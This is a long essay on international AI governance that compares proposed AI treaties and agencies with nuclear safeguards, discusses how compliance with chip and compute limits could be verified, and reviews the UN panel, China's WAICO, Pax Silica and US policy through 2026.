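The stakes for companies and governments are also much higher with AI. DuPont could give up the 2% of its revenue that came from CFCs, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides their models. The United States and the Soviet Union could accept limits on CFCs during the Cold War because spray cans and refrigerators had almost no bearing on military power. American and Chinese leaders think AI affects military power, so each would want much stronger proof that the other was complying. Air samples from Korea and Japan exposed illegal foam factories in China without anyone entering the country. An illicit training run leaves no trace in the air, and checking for one would probably require access to the data centre or its chips.

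## Nuclear technology and the proposals for an international AI agency

Governments already let international inspectors into nuclear plants and laboratories to check that no one is diverting material to weapons. Nuclear technology resembles AI in ways that the seabed and the ozone layer don't. Governments and companies own it, nearly all of it is inside national borders, and the same equipment can serve civilian or military purposes. It may therefore be a better model for regulating AI than any commons, and many proposals for an international AI agency copy nuclear institutions.

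### The 1946 plan for international ownership

The first resolution of the UN General Assembly, in January 1946, created a commission to work out how to eliminate atomic weapons while letting every country use atomic energy peacefully. *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021) compares the scientists who pressed for controls on nuclear technology with the AI researchers most vocal in calling for international rules.

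Dean Acheson, a senior official at the US State Department, set up a panel to design an American proposal. David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power company, chaired it, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the ideas. The panel's report, published in March, rejected the most obvious scheme, in which each country would run its own nuclear industry, promise to use it peacefully and admit inspectors. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what its owners intended.

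The Acheson-Lilienthal plan would instead have created an international Atomic Development Authority to own or manage uranium mines, enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium. Countries could have done less dangerous work under licence, such as medical research with radioactive isotopes. Cheating would have been easier to recognise, because only the Authority could enrich uranium and any national enrichment plant would therefore be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The Authority would also have spread its plants among several countries, so that no government could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its own soil.

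President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the UN in June 1946. Baruch kept most of it but added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. Acheson thought this added little, because punishing a great power would mean war whatever the treaty said. Under the plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the new system was working.

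Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would ban atomic weapons, destroy them within three months, and work out controls afterwards. The Soviet government objected that the United States and its allies had a majority at the UN, so an Authority free of the veto could end up running part of Soviet industry on their behalf. It also objected that inspectors would open up a closed country while the Americans kept their bombs and the knowledge of how to make more. The Americans saw no reason to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

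In December the UN commission approved a version of Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Baruch's changes made agreement harder, but the original plan might well have failed too, since Stalin had already ordered an urgent bomb programme and the Soviet government opposed the foreign ownership and inspection that Lilienthal had proposed.

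International ownership of AI would face another obstacle because private companies own frontier AI. In 1946, by contrast, the US government owned the American nuclear industry and could offer to hand it over. Companies have also outspent governments on AI research. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, notes that in 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, while Google spent as much on DeepMind alone.

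### The bargain that followed

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a different idea to the UN, "Atoms for Peace". Countries with nuclear technology would share it, and recipients would promise not to use it for weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote peaceful uses and check that they stayed peaceful.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, turned this into a general bargain. It recognises as nuclear powers the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections. In return, they may use nuclear energy, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

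President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade. Nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty helped limit the number, but many countries also went without nuclear weapons because the United States or the Soviet Union protected them and pressed them not to build their own. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

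Sharing nuclear technology also risked helping countries build weapons. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. An AI agency that offered countries access to powerful models in return for good behaviour would take a similar risk.

The IAEA is a small organisation. In 2021, Chesterman put its budget at $700 million and its staff at around 2,500. A board drawn from member states oversees its work and meets five times a year. If inspectors find a violation, the board can report it to the Security Council, but the agency cannot punish anyone.

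### Counting nuclear material

IAEA inspections, known as safeguards, work much like the audit of a warehouse. The operator of a plant records what comes in, what goes out and what is left, and inspectors check the records against their own measurements. The difference is the "material unaccounted for":

*opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg, it should end with 110 kg. If inspectors find only 107 kg, someone may have taken 3 kg, or the measurements may be slightly wrong. Seals and cameras help inspectors decide which. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough to make a bomb, and it aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month, because a country could turn it into a weapon quickly.

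Small measurement errors matter in large plants. If a factory separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1%, inspectors can't rule out the loss of 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors at such plants therefore monitor the process as well as the totals.

Iraq exposed a more serious weakness: the IAEA had kept to the places and materials that Iraq declared, although it had a legal right to request special inspections elsewhere. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, where the declared material appeared to be in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors with much wider powers discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

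In 1997 the IAEA's board adopted a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, to close this gap. A country that accepts it must report much more, including uranium mining, research on the fuel cycle and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit more places, often with a day's notice, and can wipe surfaces for microscopic particles that reveal secret enrichment. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary. Iran stopped applying it in 2021, and after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA could no longer account for the country's highly enriched uranium.

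### Designs for an AI agency

Chesterman proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would enforce a few "red lines", chiefly against weapons that choose their targets without meaningful human control, and against AI that people might be unable to control or contain. States would also have to make sure that every AI system could be traced to an identifiable owner, operator or manufacturer. He would leave most other regulation to national governments, and thinks comprehensive global regulation of AI is probably undesirable.

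Chesterman's proposed agency would offer a bargain like the IAEA's, in which countries without advanced AI gain access to its benefits and the leading countries gain some assurance against the technology's spread. The agency would also collect reports of AI emergencies. Governments agreed to report nuclear accidents promptly only after the Soviet Union was slow to disclose the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Chesterman expects them to accept a similar duty for AI soon after the first real emergency, if not before. Under such a duty, Australia might have learned of the Medicare breach months earlier, if the duty also covered incidents with minor effects.

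In 2023 Robert Trager, a political scientist at Oxford, and his co-authors proposed that an international organisation should certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether each country had adopted minimum standards for civilian AI and was enforcing them. Members would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell them chips. In aviation, a UN agency similarly audits how governments oversee their airlines, and airlines from a country with poor oversight can lose access to foreign airports. Certifying countries requires far fewer international inspectors than certifying every company, but a government could certify its own firms too generously unless someone else also inspected the firms.

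Belfield (2024) combines these ideas in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. National regulators would assess risky models before approving them and require data centres to report how they are used. An international agency would monitor the regulators, and a separate "Secure Chips Agreement" would deny advanced chips to countries without an approved system.

Other proposals emphasize the treaty more than the agency. In 2024, Duncan Cass-Beggs and co-authors proposed a framework convention on global AI challenges in a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. Villalobos and Maas explain in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (2024) that a framework convention begins with general duties, which later protocols specify. The Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol protected the ozone layer this way. This approach lets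 countries join before they agree on details, but the first stage may achieve as little as the Vienna Convention did by itself, and countries might never agree on the most important AI protocol.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would put every model trained above a set amount of compute under close oversight. A network of government AI safety institutes would audit each model and its developer's security and management, and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

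The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects human extinction if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence, AI far smarter than people at every mental task. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They argue that other countries have to be included because, if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months.

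Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager revived the idea behind the 1946 plan in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024). A single international body with a monopoly on advanced AI would need less intrusive monitoring than many national projects would, because any other project would be a violation. However, countries would have to give up more sovereignty. The researchers compared this monopoly with a non-proliferation treaty and with limits that countries verify in each other's territory, and concluded that it was too soon to tell which was most feasible.

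Calls for a treaty grew in the autumn of 2026. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (2026), Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Beatrice Walton wrote that technology leaders' own warnings made work on international law urgent. A day later, in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the international body that inspects chemical weapons, pointed out that the world had already governed dangers ranging from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. Robinson had earlier complained, in *Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI*, that the promises companies made in Seoul were only voluntary.

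In November, the law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) argued in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In the earlier invented example of two countries, however, each government did better by cheating. Restraint would be rational only if racing also endangered the winner, or if cheats were likely to be caught and end up worse off. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they contend that governments can limit frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

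### Can inspectors count chips instead?

Chips are AI's closest equivalent to plutonium, because both are physical and hard to make. The comparison is much weaker for the model weights trained on those chips.

| | Plutonium | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How much matters** | About 8 kg | Usually thousands, running for weeks or months | One file or set of files |
| **How someone gets more** | Reactors and separation plants | A few very advanced factories | Copying |
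| **What can give it away** | Radiation and tiny particles | Sales records, heat and electricity use | Very little |
| **What finding it proves** | The owner has material for a bomb | The owner could be doing many things | The model's abilities, if testing reveals them |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that governments could start with simple methods. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. They would track chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres, because these may be hard to spot and several sites can now work together on one training run.

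Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal what it is doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the remaining work into checking what a country declares and looking for what it has not declared. Inspectors in Iraq had concentrated on the first and missed the second. Baker and colleagues suggest six largely independent checks:

- security features inside the chips that record what they do
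- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors, such as power meters, that estimate how hard the chips are working
- protection and rewards for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- spying by national intelligence agencies

The sensors come closest to nuclear accounting. A data centre would declare everything its chips had done, and inspectors would repeat a sample of the work on a computer that both sides trusted. They would then check whether the declared work explained all the computing the sensors had measured. Small gaps add up over time, as they do with plutonium. If each chip does 500 trillion useful operations a second, 10,000 chips can do about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations in a month. If 1% of that went unexplained every month, it would be enough after eight months to train a model with 10²⁴ operations, the level above which MIRI's treaty would ban training.

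Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every practical problem they identified, but many of the devices have not been built or tested, and countries could probably evade the technical checks for now. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin sooner, though their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to its organisers. Scher and Thiergart likewise say most of the methods they studied need years of research, although inspectors with enough physical access could often do without those methods. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful about limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips. Developers could still use the chips to answer users' questions, but using them in a large training run would be inefficient.

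Inspecting the model itself is harder. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors under a US-Soviet missile treaty used neutron detectors to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked the same from the outside. No instrument can do this for AI yet, because researchers have no agreed way to establish from a model's internal workings that it won't cause harm. AI's peaceful and harmful uses are also harder to separate, because the same skill can often help both a chemist and a poisoner, whereas most power stations use uranium that is much less enriched than the uranium in bombs.

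In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile devices that contain AI, especially weapons. Inspectors might therefore be able to enforce Chesterman's red line against uncontrollable AI, at least for large training runs, but not the one against autonomous weapons.

War on the Rocks places large computing clusters between nuclear and biological technology in ease of verification. The same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, which is one reason the treaty banning biological weapons still has no permanent inspection system. A cluster of thousands of chips is a large physical object, so verifying AI looks more feasible than inspecting every laboratory that could make a biological weapon, though less conclusive than weighing plutonium.

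### Copies, cheaper training and time to respond

MIRI's treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require official approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. No one could keep more than 16 H100-type chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would take two weeks to reach the approval threshold and about four years to reach the ban. A hidden centre with 5,000 chips could reach the ban in less than five days. Baker and colleagues designed their system to oversee thousands of chips running for months, so MIRI's much lower limits would require closer monitoring.

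If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would fall below the limit in MIRI's proposed ban in just over four years. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but it would eventually cover ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, and would use interviews and whistleblowers to enforce this. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how to check such restrictions. Scientists can develop new ideas without a factory, and monitoring what they study is far more intrusive than counting chips.

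Copying is a more immediate problem. Stealing a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the theft doesn't show up in an inventory as missing plutonium would, and the thief avoids the training run that inspectors would look for. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it. Strong security at data centres could prevent some thefts but would do nothing about open-weight models. By Scher and colleagues' figures, two of these, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took four to five times as much computing to train as their proposed ban would allow. An agreement could stop anyone from training a successor from scratch, but people could go on using and adapting the existing copies.

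In *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, Bayer (2025) concludes that computing power, data and code are poor means of controlling AI, because people can create, steal or copy them. She fears that strict bans would drive development underground, as Prohibition did with alcohol. Her proposed organisation would include companies as well as states and would supervise the software connections through which powerful models reach networks and other programs. A developer that broke the rules could lose its access keys. This could help with services that companies run themselves, but someone with an open-weight model could write their own connections without a key.

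Even a successful pause might become harder to maintain as countries installed more chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a mathematical example in which a follower starts six months behind the leader and both double their computing power every six months during a pause. At first, a follower that secretly resumed its work would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader paused. Two years into the pause, it would need only 5.7 months, so the leader would have less than half the time to detect the cheating and respond.

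Monitoring then has to improve and becomes more expensive. In Gan's example, the deal remains worthwhile for both countries for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. These figures depend on assumed values and aren't forecasts, but they illustrate a real difference from nuclear safeguards. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays at roughly eight kilograms from year to year, whereas the stock of chips in a paused data centre can grow. Limiting new chips as well as training would keep the deal worthwhile for longer.

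### Who keeps the dangerous technology?

The NPT let five countries keep the weapons it denied to everyone else. Chesterman quotes the IAEA's own history as calling the agency "essentially irrelevant" to the Cold War arms race. India and others have long complained that the treaty divides the world into privileged and lesser states. The same bargain, applied directly to AI, would restrain the countries that are behind, although the leading countries will probably produce the most dangerous models.

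An arms control treaty between rivals may fit the leading countries better. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) is perhaps the closest precedent. Under it, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their missiles and bombers and to let each other verify the cuts. The leading AI powers could inspect each other under similar terms while an agency supervises everyone else. But START-style agreements also depend on political relations. Russia suspended its participation in the latest one, New START, in 2023 and accused the United States of breaking it.

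The Chemical Weapons Convention is a more equal model. It bans chemical weapons for all 193 parties, including the great powers, and its inspectors check private chemical plants as well as military stockpiles. Article III of a draft treaty published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites the convention. But armies could give up poison gas because they had other effective weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, and AI may not have one.

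*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a discussion of a proposed treaty to ban superintelligence, argues that nuclear weapons gave their owners an advantage, while a superintelligence that no one could control would kill its owners too. If leaders believed this, each would have reason to stop developing it even without a substitute. The argument is much weaker for systems that stay under control, because these could give a country a large military advantage. A treaty would also have to distinguish the two kinds of system before anyone knew for certain which would stay under control.

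### Who controls the agency?

MIRI's agreement would begin with an executive council of only the United States and China. That could make decisions faster, but it would give two governments power over everyone else's access to chips. The agreement could also protect the leading companies, since newcomers might never get permission to catch up. Chesterman's bargain would offset some of this by sharing AI's benefits, though other countries might reasonably want a vote as well. An agency could give them seats on its board, reserve computing time for them and set a date for reviewing the limits.

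Koonin, in a sceptical paper for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, adds that long-term restraint would be unpopular because AI is so useful. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would sacrifice some benefits, give up the American lead and hurt industry, though it would leave current AI services running. If they are right about the danger, those losses are small by comparison. But a government that thinks the danger is much lower could reasonably prefer oversight of risky models to a general halt.

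A powerful world regulator might also do harm. Officials who track every large group of chips could steal trade secrets, favour their own countries' companies or switch off a rival's data centres. Restrictions on research would be even easier to abuse, because a government could call its political critics a danger to the agreement. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan creates some risk of authoritarian rule, although they think this risk is smaller than the risk if the AI race continues. Baker and colleagues would limit inspections to large-scale computing, use methods that keep models and data confidential, and require several parties to approve any enforcement through the chips themselves.

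The IAEA shows that an agency can inspect without governing. It can ask to enter a building and report a refusal, but member states decide what to do next. This limits the damage a corrupt or biased agency could do, but an AI agency built the same way could discover an illegal training run and be unable to stop it.

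## The United Nations, China and the United States on governing AI

No international agency can yet inspect AI developers, let alone stop them. The bodies that governments have set up so far gather evidence, hold discussions or help their members obtain the technology. China and the United States each lead a group, and neither belongs to the other's.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and their job is to describe the evidence without telling governments what to do. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the Nobel Peace Prize.

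The panel published its first findings in July 2026 in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries had the other 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. China therefore had a fifth of America's computing power on this measure but produced more than half as many notable models. The count doesn't measure quality, but the difference is another sign that computing power is only a rough guide to what a country can build.

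Companies produced 91% of the notable models, so they make many of the decisions about safeguards and release. The panel found more than 40 types of governance instrument in use and described them as fragmented and "concentrated at the corporate level". *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), a comment from the British think tank Chatham House, summed up this governance as "largely voluntary". The panel noted that developers set their own danger thresholds without outside verification, and that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

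However, the panel found little evidence on whether any of these instruments work. Its report gives good reason to doubt that self-regulation is enough, but it doesn't show that laws or treaties would do better.

The panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to act but may get it too late. Governments faced a similar problem with CFCs, but the ozone treaty's expert panels advise member countries that can tighten binding limits. No treaty turns the AI panel's findings into rules, and its chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

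The General Assembly also limited the panel to non-military AI, so the panel can't assess the uses that rival governments probably fear most. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a United Nations (2026) press release.

### What governments wanted in Geneva

On July 6 and 7 in Geneva, the UN held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum that can't make binding rules. According to Tanner and colleagues, it was the first international AI forum to bring all 193 member states together with companies, academics and civil society.

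In the six months before the meeting, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, equipment and institutions) first. Most other groups ranked safety first.

Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate, so their answer is unsurprising. The United Nations panel cites an estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. A ranking of governments gives Togo's priorities as much weight as China's, although of the two, only China could do much to prevent a disaster at a frontier laboratory.

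Capacity-building can improve safety. The panel reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. In Tigrinya, a language spoken in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Local testers could catch such errors, which a laboratory in California might never look for. They could also check whether a model's safeguards detect local frauds, such as mobile-money scams. Testing a finished model locally would do much less against dangers that arise during training abroad.

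At the opening session, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a child safety pledge, guaranteed access to AI for developing countries and renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030. He also again called for controls on autonomous weapons, although the dialogue's mandate excludes military AI. The United States sent a White House adviser, who stressed adoption and economic growth, while the European Union warned of a race to the bottom.

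The dialogue's next session will be in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has authorised none after that. Guterres's term ends this month. Chatham House notes that the next secretary-general can't single-handedly abolish the dialogue but could give it low priority.

Companies have a more prominent role in a third UN initiative, the AI for Good Global Commission, which the International Telecommunication Union helped to launch in July. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. Its first priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline. Companies have money and equipment that could help connect them, and a commercial interest in gaining new users. They would face a much greater conflict of interest if the commission discussed limits on their models.

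### The Council of Europe's convention

The first treaty to set binding rules on AI came from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan signed in 2025, but China has not.

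A signature doesn't make the rules binding. The convention takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. In September 2025, a year after it opened for signature, it still had too few ratifications.

Governments that ratify the convention must make sure that their own use of AI respects human rights, including work that companies do on their behalf. For instance, people whose rights an AI system seriously affects must be able to get enough information to challenge its use. Governments must also address the risks that other private companies create, but they can either apply the convention's obligations to those companies or take "other appropriate measures".

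The AI convention's flexibility made it easier for countries with different legal systems to sign, but two governments could both comply while one regulates its developers strictly and the other relies largely on guidance. This is the most important gap for frontier AI. The Outer Space Treaty, by contrast, makes a state answer for its companies' activities as if they were its own.

The convention also excludes national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is exempt too, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. OpenAI's two pauses concerned models it had not released, so the convention might not have covered the work that alarmed the company.

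Members would report to each other on what they had done, and each would need a national body to oversee compliance. The convention creates no international inspectors or fines. Its main value is probably that it gives citizens and courts a standard for judging their own governments' use of AI, which is worth having but has little to do with preventing a worldwide catastrophe.

### China's organisation and its export controls

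China has built a new organisation instead of relying only on the UN. On July 16, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Viet Nam signed two weeks later, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Cao and Sun (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua, in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, that by November WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement.

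WAICO's relationship to the UN is ambiguous. The agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. But China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as an attempt to shape governance outside the UN system. Guterres attended the signing and told the conference that "Every nation needs a seat at the table", as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

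A council of member states will make WAICO's decisions, supported by a secretariat, according to the international lawyer Magliveras (2026). The council needs two-thirds of the members for a quorum. It seeks consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. If all 38 founders ratified, 26 would be a quorum and as few as 18 could pass a decision. A single objector therefore couldn't block every decision, unlike in the UN's committee on outer space, where this can happen.

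Faster voting won't necessarily lead WAICO to adopt safety rules. The United States isn't a member, so strict rules on frontier AI would mostly restrain China, which founded and hosts the organisation. For now, China emphasises practical help for developing countries. Xi Jinping promised them 5,000 training places over five years, a modest number for so many countries.

Some participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised saw WAICO as more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They said it had no Western members and few African ones. The criticism about African membership seems unfair, because The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* counted ten African countries among the original signatories. Another suggestion was that China had done more to build other countries' capacity through open-weight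 models than through diplomacy. These models offer real independence, but users can also remove their safeguards.

Chinese officials present this as an alternative to American dominance. Xi said AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country" and warned of "new historical injustices", DW reported. Xinhua described WAICO as a way to make AI an international public good. Open-weight models fit the economic definition of a public good, but the advanced chips that developing countries also lack do not.

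China is also preparing ways to withhold AI. On October 16 its government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already made public in papers or open-source releases would be exempt. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology could still be exported freely and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse.

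A country can, without contradiction, support shared rules and refuse to export its most dangerous technology, as nuclear suppliers do. But the draft would let Beijing alone decide which foreign projects could go ahead. Governments that turn to China because they fear losing access to American AI could face a similar risk with Chinese AI.

### Pax Silica and American policy

The American counterpart to WAICO is Pax Silica, a trade and security group that the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and critical minerals. Its founding declaration isn't binding. Ten partners, including Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union, joined at a summit in June 2026, bringing the number of signatories to 24, according to Tanner and colleagues. Taiwan endorsed the principles separately.

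Pax Silica has the support of the governments where Nvidia, ASML and TSMC are based. The United Nations panel lists all three among firms with at least 80% of the world market at their stage of the supply chain. Scott Barrett's analysis of the Montreal Protocol suggests that trade restrictions work when their supporters control enough of the market. By that measure, Pax Silica would be a strong base for an AI treaty with a chip embargo. But it has no safety rules to enforce, and its members joined to cooperate on supply chains and investment.

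One of its first projects may still help treaty inspectors. The State Department wants to fund a system that records where chips and minerals come from so that they can pass through customs faster, starting with Panama's ports. Inspectors would want much the same records to follow chips from the factory to the data centre.

The US government has openly opposed global regulation of AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. He preferred cooperation between sovereign nations to international bureaucracy, and argued that a fixation on social equity, climate and existential risk would obstruct progress. In February 2026, 117 countries voted to approve the members of the UN's scientific panel,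 and only the United States and Paraguay voted against them. American diplomats said the panel overreached the UN's mandate.

Kratsios's argument about bureaucracy is partly persuasive against a large regulator that approves ordinary uses of AI. It doesn't rebut the case for a narrow agreement between states, which would also be cooperation between sovereign nations. President Trump had offered an example the day before, when he told the General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, using AI for verification. Verifying that ban is a different task from inspecting AI, but his government evidently didn't object to all international verification.

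At home, the administration combines voluntary arrangements with sudden intervention. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that created a secret process to identify the most advanced models. Developers can choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before release. The order rules out mandatory licensing, and Tanner and colleagues point out that it doesn't directly mention testing. The order also puts the Treasury and security agencies in charge and gives the government's technical standards agency an advisory role. A company could cooperate fully without the public learning whether anyone had examined its model properly.

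Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and didn't let them return until July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

This episode is evidence that governments can control AI companies. The United States cut off customers worldwide from two leading models without a treaty or a new law. But it acted alone and for its own reasons, and customers in other countries had no vote and no way to appeal.

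Three days after the executive order, Trump signed a memorandum telling agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. A company that enforces its own rules could therefore lose government business. Voluntary commitments are less reliable when keeping them displeases a major customer, and here that customer is also the government that would otherwise regulate the company.

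Trump's tone changed somewhat in the autumn. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. An agreement that bound both countries could meet his condition about China, but it is too early to tell whether he would accept one or was giving a reason to avoid it.

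### Access, a voice and the Manchester Compact

Countries without frontier developers mainly want a say in the rules and access to AI that a foreign government can't suddenly cut off. The American restrictions in June made the demand for access more urgent. Participants in the Tanner and colleagues discussion said that many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance about continued access to American models, and that some firms were switching to Chinese models or using both.

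The demand for access can work against safety rules. Chatham House argues that middle powers' anxiety about losing access has made them less willing to support strict governance. A government that hopes to buy US chips has little reason to lead a campaign for limits that Washington opposes. Countries that want their own systems may also prefer open-weight models, which are the hardest kind to control through any agreement.

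Some governments avoid choosing sides. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica about three weeks before it helped to found WAICO, and belonging to both gives it two possible sources of technology and training. If more countries did the same, neither group could easily become an exclusive bloc, and the shared members might carry technical proposals between them.

These countries have little frontier AI to offer, but some have other things the leading countries need. Pax Silica's new partners include Chile and Argentina, which mine lithium, and Panama, which controls a major shipping route. Such countries could ask for a role in testing models, or for prompt notice of incidents, in return for minerals or cooperation on trade. They would have more influence if they negotiated together, because a large buyer can otherwise play suppliers off against each other.

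Britain has proposed a broader agreement. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will chair the G20, a forum of major economies, in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use the chair to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

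The G20 is a sensible place to try, because its members include the United States, China and several large developing countries. But it works by consensus and its declarations aren't binding, so the compact could easily end up as a list of principles. A promise to allow independent checks means little unless it specifies who may enter a laboratory, what they can see and whom they can tell.

Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter. That order seems hard to justify for rules that would be worthwhile even if Britain acted alone. Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, could begin with a legal duty to report serious incidents. It would then have a working law to show other G20 members.

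### Waiting for a crisis

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically feasible only after a crisis, when the drawbacks of inaction outweigh those of cooperation.

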